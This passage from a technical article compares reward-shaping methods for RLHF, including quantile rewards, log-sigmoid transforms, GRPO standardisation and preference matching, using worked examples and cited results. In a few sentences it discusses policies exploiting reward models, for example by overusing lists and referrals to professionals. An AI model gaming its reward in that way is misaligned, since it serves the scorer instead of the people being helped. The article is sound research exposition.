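On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%.

These results are good, but they don't isolate the effect of the uniform shape. REBEL is the closest comparison because it keeps the original reward spacing, but it also differs from QRPO by training on pairs. The Magpie-Air runs used a single reference response per prompt to estimate the quantile, so each estimate was either 0 or 1. The mean minimises squared error, so a network that generalises across prompts can still learn the true quantile from these noisy targets. QRPO evidently works without precise rewards, at least on that dataset.

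### What closed prompts lose

Suppose the original reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a share p of the reference policy's answers to a question are right. Right answers get a quantile reward of 1, because every response has an original reward of at most 1. Wrong answers get 1 − p, the share of responses that are wrong. The gap between the two quantile rewards is p, so it is smallest on the hardest questions.

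| Right before training | Right after training, original rewards (β = 0.1) | Right after training, quantile rewards (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 23% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 1.1% |

A smaller β would fix this. With β = 0.001, the policy in the last row would be right 99.6% of the time. But on an open-ended prompt, the same β would put nearly all the probability on the very best responses.

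Ties also mean that the rewards are no longer uniform, so the formula for Z fails. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues suggest sampling responses to estimate how common each value is. In the right-or-wrong case, this gives

Z(x) = (1 − p)e^((1−p)/β) + p e^(1/β).

Z then depends on the prompt again, and computing it requires an estimate of p. They include this case for completeness and do not settle how noisy the estimates would be.

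Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, so replacing their scores with ranks turns negligible differences into large ones. Suppose a reward model gives the six possible rolls of a die scores spaced 0.001 apart. The ranks run from 1/6 to 1, and with β = 0.1 the policy favours the highest-scoring roll over the lowest-scoring one by about 4,200 to 1.

A different function f can repair this, because Z is still known for any f:

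Z = ∫ e^(f(t)/β) dt from 0 to 1.

For the rainbow question, f could be 0 for the lowest eighth of responses and 1 for the rest, which gives seven high rewards for every low one. In general, a developer can produce any target distribution by using its inverse cumulative distribution function as f, including the asymmetric shapes that no prompt-dependent utility function can produce. This method works with an ordinary reward model, but the developer still has to know which shape each prompt should have.

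### Flattening rewards above a good response

An earlier method changes the spacing near the top without imposing one distribution on every prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward r with

u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response that is good enough.

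To derive this, they define a response as good if a person would prefer it to the reference response. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of this is sigmoid(r − r_ref). They want a policy proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · P(y is good)^(1/β),

which for β = 1 is the distribution of the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. By the policy formula, u therefore has to be log P(y is good).

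Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the original rewards make the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's ten times what it was under the reference policy. The transformed rewards raise that ratio by only 1%.

Gaps between rewards shrink above the reference response and stay almost the same below it. Two responses that score 6 and 4 above the reference end up 0.02 apart, while two that score 2 and 4 below it end up 1.9 apart. This suits closed prompts with many right answers, since the right answers bunch together near the top and wrong answers stay well below them. No one has to label the prompt, but the reference response has to score below the right answers and above the wrong ones.

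For helpfulness, Wang's team set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the rewards of responses sampled for each prompt. For harmlessness, they set it to the reward of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". On both tasks, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original at every distance from the starting policy. It also made the policy less prone to formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored highly.

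Choosing r_ref separately for each prompt was essential. Applying the log-sigmoid with r_ref fixed at 0 gave worse results than no transformation, probably because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the shift cancels in the optimal policy.

Flattening the top of the reward range lowers the reward variance once most responses are good. Wang and colleagues accept slower learning on those prompts in return for less exploitation of the reward model. Their method is one of several such adjustments, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that the field still lacked a systematic comparison of them.

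### Standardising rewards within each prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, rescales rewards as part of its normal operation. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

The advantage calculation removes the offset and scale of a prompt's rewards but keeps their shape. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

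| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.067, 0.033, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Seven at 1, one at 0 | Seven at 0.38, one at −2.65 |

Differences in reward width between prompts therefore disappear, so a loss that gives stories a narrower range than factual answers has no lasting effect on the size of the advantages. Removing these differences prevents low variance from slowing training, but it also amplifies noise. Two die-roll responses whose rewards differ by 0.001 get advantages as large as those for right and wrong answers.

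*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training recommender systems by rewarding each recommendation according to the share of people who named the item. If only one response in a group names an item that anyone chose, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 chose the item or all 40 did. With rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of eight, the scaling factor varies by at most a factor of about 1.5. One training run with fractional rewards diverged, but another with a limit on length was stable, so divergence isn't inevitable.

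Standardisation also gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If a share p of a prompt's responses are right, the standard deviation of their rewards is √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, dividing by it gives each improvement in p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1% or 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that training then maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p.

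In a group of two, even the shape of the rewards is lost. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the reward difference remains, so the better response gets 1 and the worse one gets −1.

Standardising rewards can undo a proper scoring rule. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and a policy trained on the Brier score samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores better if it rains, and 0.7 scores better if it stays dry. Standardising the two scores gives the forecast of 1 an advantage of 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, an average of +0.4. Training therefore pushes the policy towards false certainty, although the Brier score itself favours the honest forecast of 0.7.

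*AlphaBet* (2026) found this effect in language models trained to forecast events. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, standardising it made the forecasts worse on both scores. The main fault was overconfidence. The difference in accuracy was not significant, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm. This is the clearest evidence here that rescaling rewards can harm a policy's calibration.

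Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, combine GRPO with a method based on Razin's theorem. Before computing advantages, they maximize the variance of each group's rewards without changing the average or reversing the order of any pair. They prove that the adjusted rewards have at most three distinct values: the top of the range, the bottom, and one in between. If the reference policy gives four stories equal probability, rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. If seven right answers get 1 and one wrong answer gets 0, the rewards don't change, because the average has to stay at 7/8.

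In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Pythia models reached a higher true reward than they did with ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. The team attribute this to the higher variance, but their formula for the advantages then divides by the standard deviation, which removes any increase in scale. The improvement probably came from the new shape of the reward distribution. If so, pushing rewards into a few clumps can speed up learning even on varied chat prompts. But they measured only reward, so the effect on the variety of responses is unknown.

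### Matching the policy to people's preferences

All of these methods change the rewards and keep the usual policy objective. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, do the opposite. Su, who co-wrote the reward collapse paper, is also an author of this one. They want the policy's probabilities to follow the Bradley–Terry preferences directly:

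π(y|x) = e^(r(x, y)) / (sum of e^(r(x, y')) over all responses y').

If 60% of people prefer a comic story to a sentimental one, the policy should write the comic story 1.5 times as often as the sentimental one. Xiao's team call this preference matching.

If readers like the river and weaver metaphors from the earlier example equally, preference matching makes the trained policy equally likely to produce either one. The usual objective doesn't, because the reference policy's biases carry over to the trained policy.

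To get there, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy and maximise the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x). Writing π_PM for the preference-matching policy, this average equals

log(sum of e^r over all responses) − KL(π ‖ π_PM).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π equals π_PM. They also prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, no other penalty has this property.

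Preference matching works badly on closed prompts. Suppose "Wellington" beats each of 1,000 wrong answers 99% of the time. Each wrong answer has a weight of 1 against 99 for "Wellington", so the policy gives the right answer only 99/1,099, or 9%, of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, so someone again has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

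Meaningless text causes the same trouble on any prompt, because there are vastly more meaningless strings than sensible responses. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, reached a perplexity of 2,344 when trained with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a value this high means the output no longer reads like language. The practical version of the method applies the entropy bonus only to responses that the reference policy gives a high enough probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

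With this version, Llama-2-7B followed the reward model's preferences more closely. In one setting, the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences on pairs of responses fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

Preference matching needs accurate reward gaps more than any other method here. In the earlier story example, a matching policy would write the best of the four stories 42% of the time if it used the win rates, but 73% of the time if it used the collapsed rewards of 4, 2.8, 1.2 and 0. A policy that matches the reward model matches people's preferences only if the reward model learned from enough labels to recover their win rates.

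### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a policy end to end on rewards from prompt-dependent ranking losses. The improvements Song and colleagues report are in the reward model. Some later work comes close. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* trained several policies on 13,000 prompts with rewards tailored to each prompt, and switched off GRPO-style standardisation. But these rewards came from written criteria and automatic checks, not a ranking loss. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings for open-ended training, but its chat benchmarks don't include closed prompts. In their mixed run, Yin and colleagues took the two reward shapes from a verifier and an ordinary reward model.

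One could test the effect of reward shape directly by training two reward models on the same rankings, one with a fixed utility function and one with prompt-dependent utilities, and then training a policy on each. The policies would be compared on accuracy and calibration for closed prompts, and on quality and variety for open-ended ones. A third reward model, with the utilities for closed and open-ended prompts swapped, would show whether matching the shape to the prompt matters or whether any change of shape has the same effect.

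The test would also have to control for reward variance. Two-valued rewards have three times the variance of evenly spread ones on the same interval, so a policy might learn faster from them for that reason alone. Rescaling each prompt type's rewards by a fixed factor would equalise the average variance at the start of training without the distortions caused by GRPO's group-by-group rescaling.
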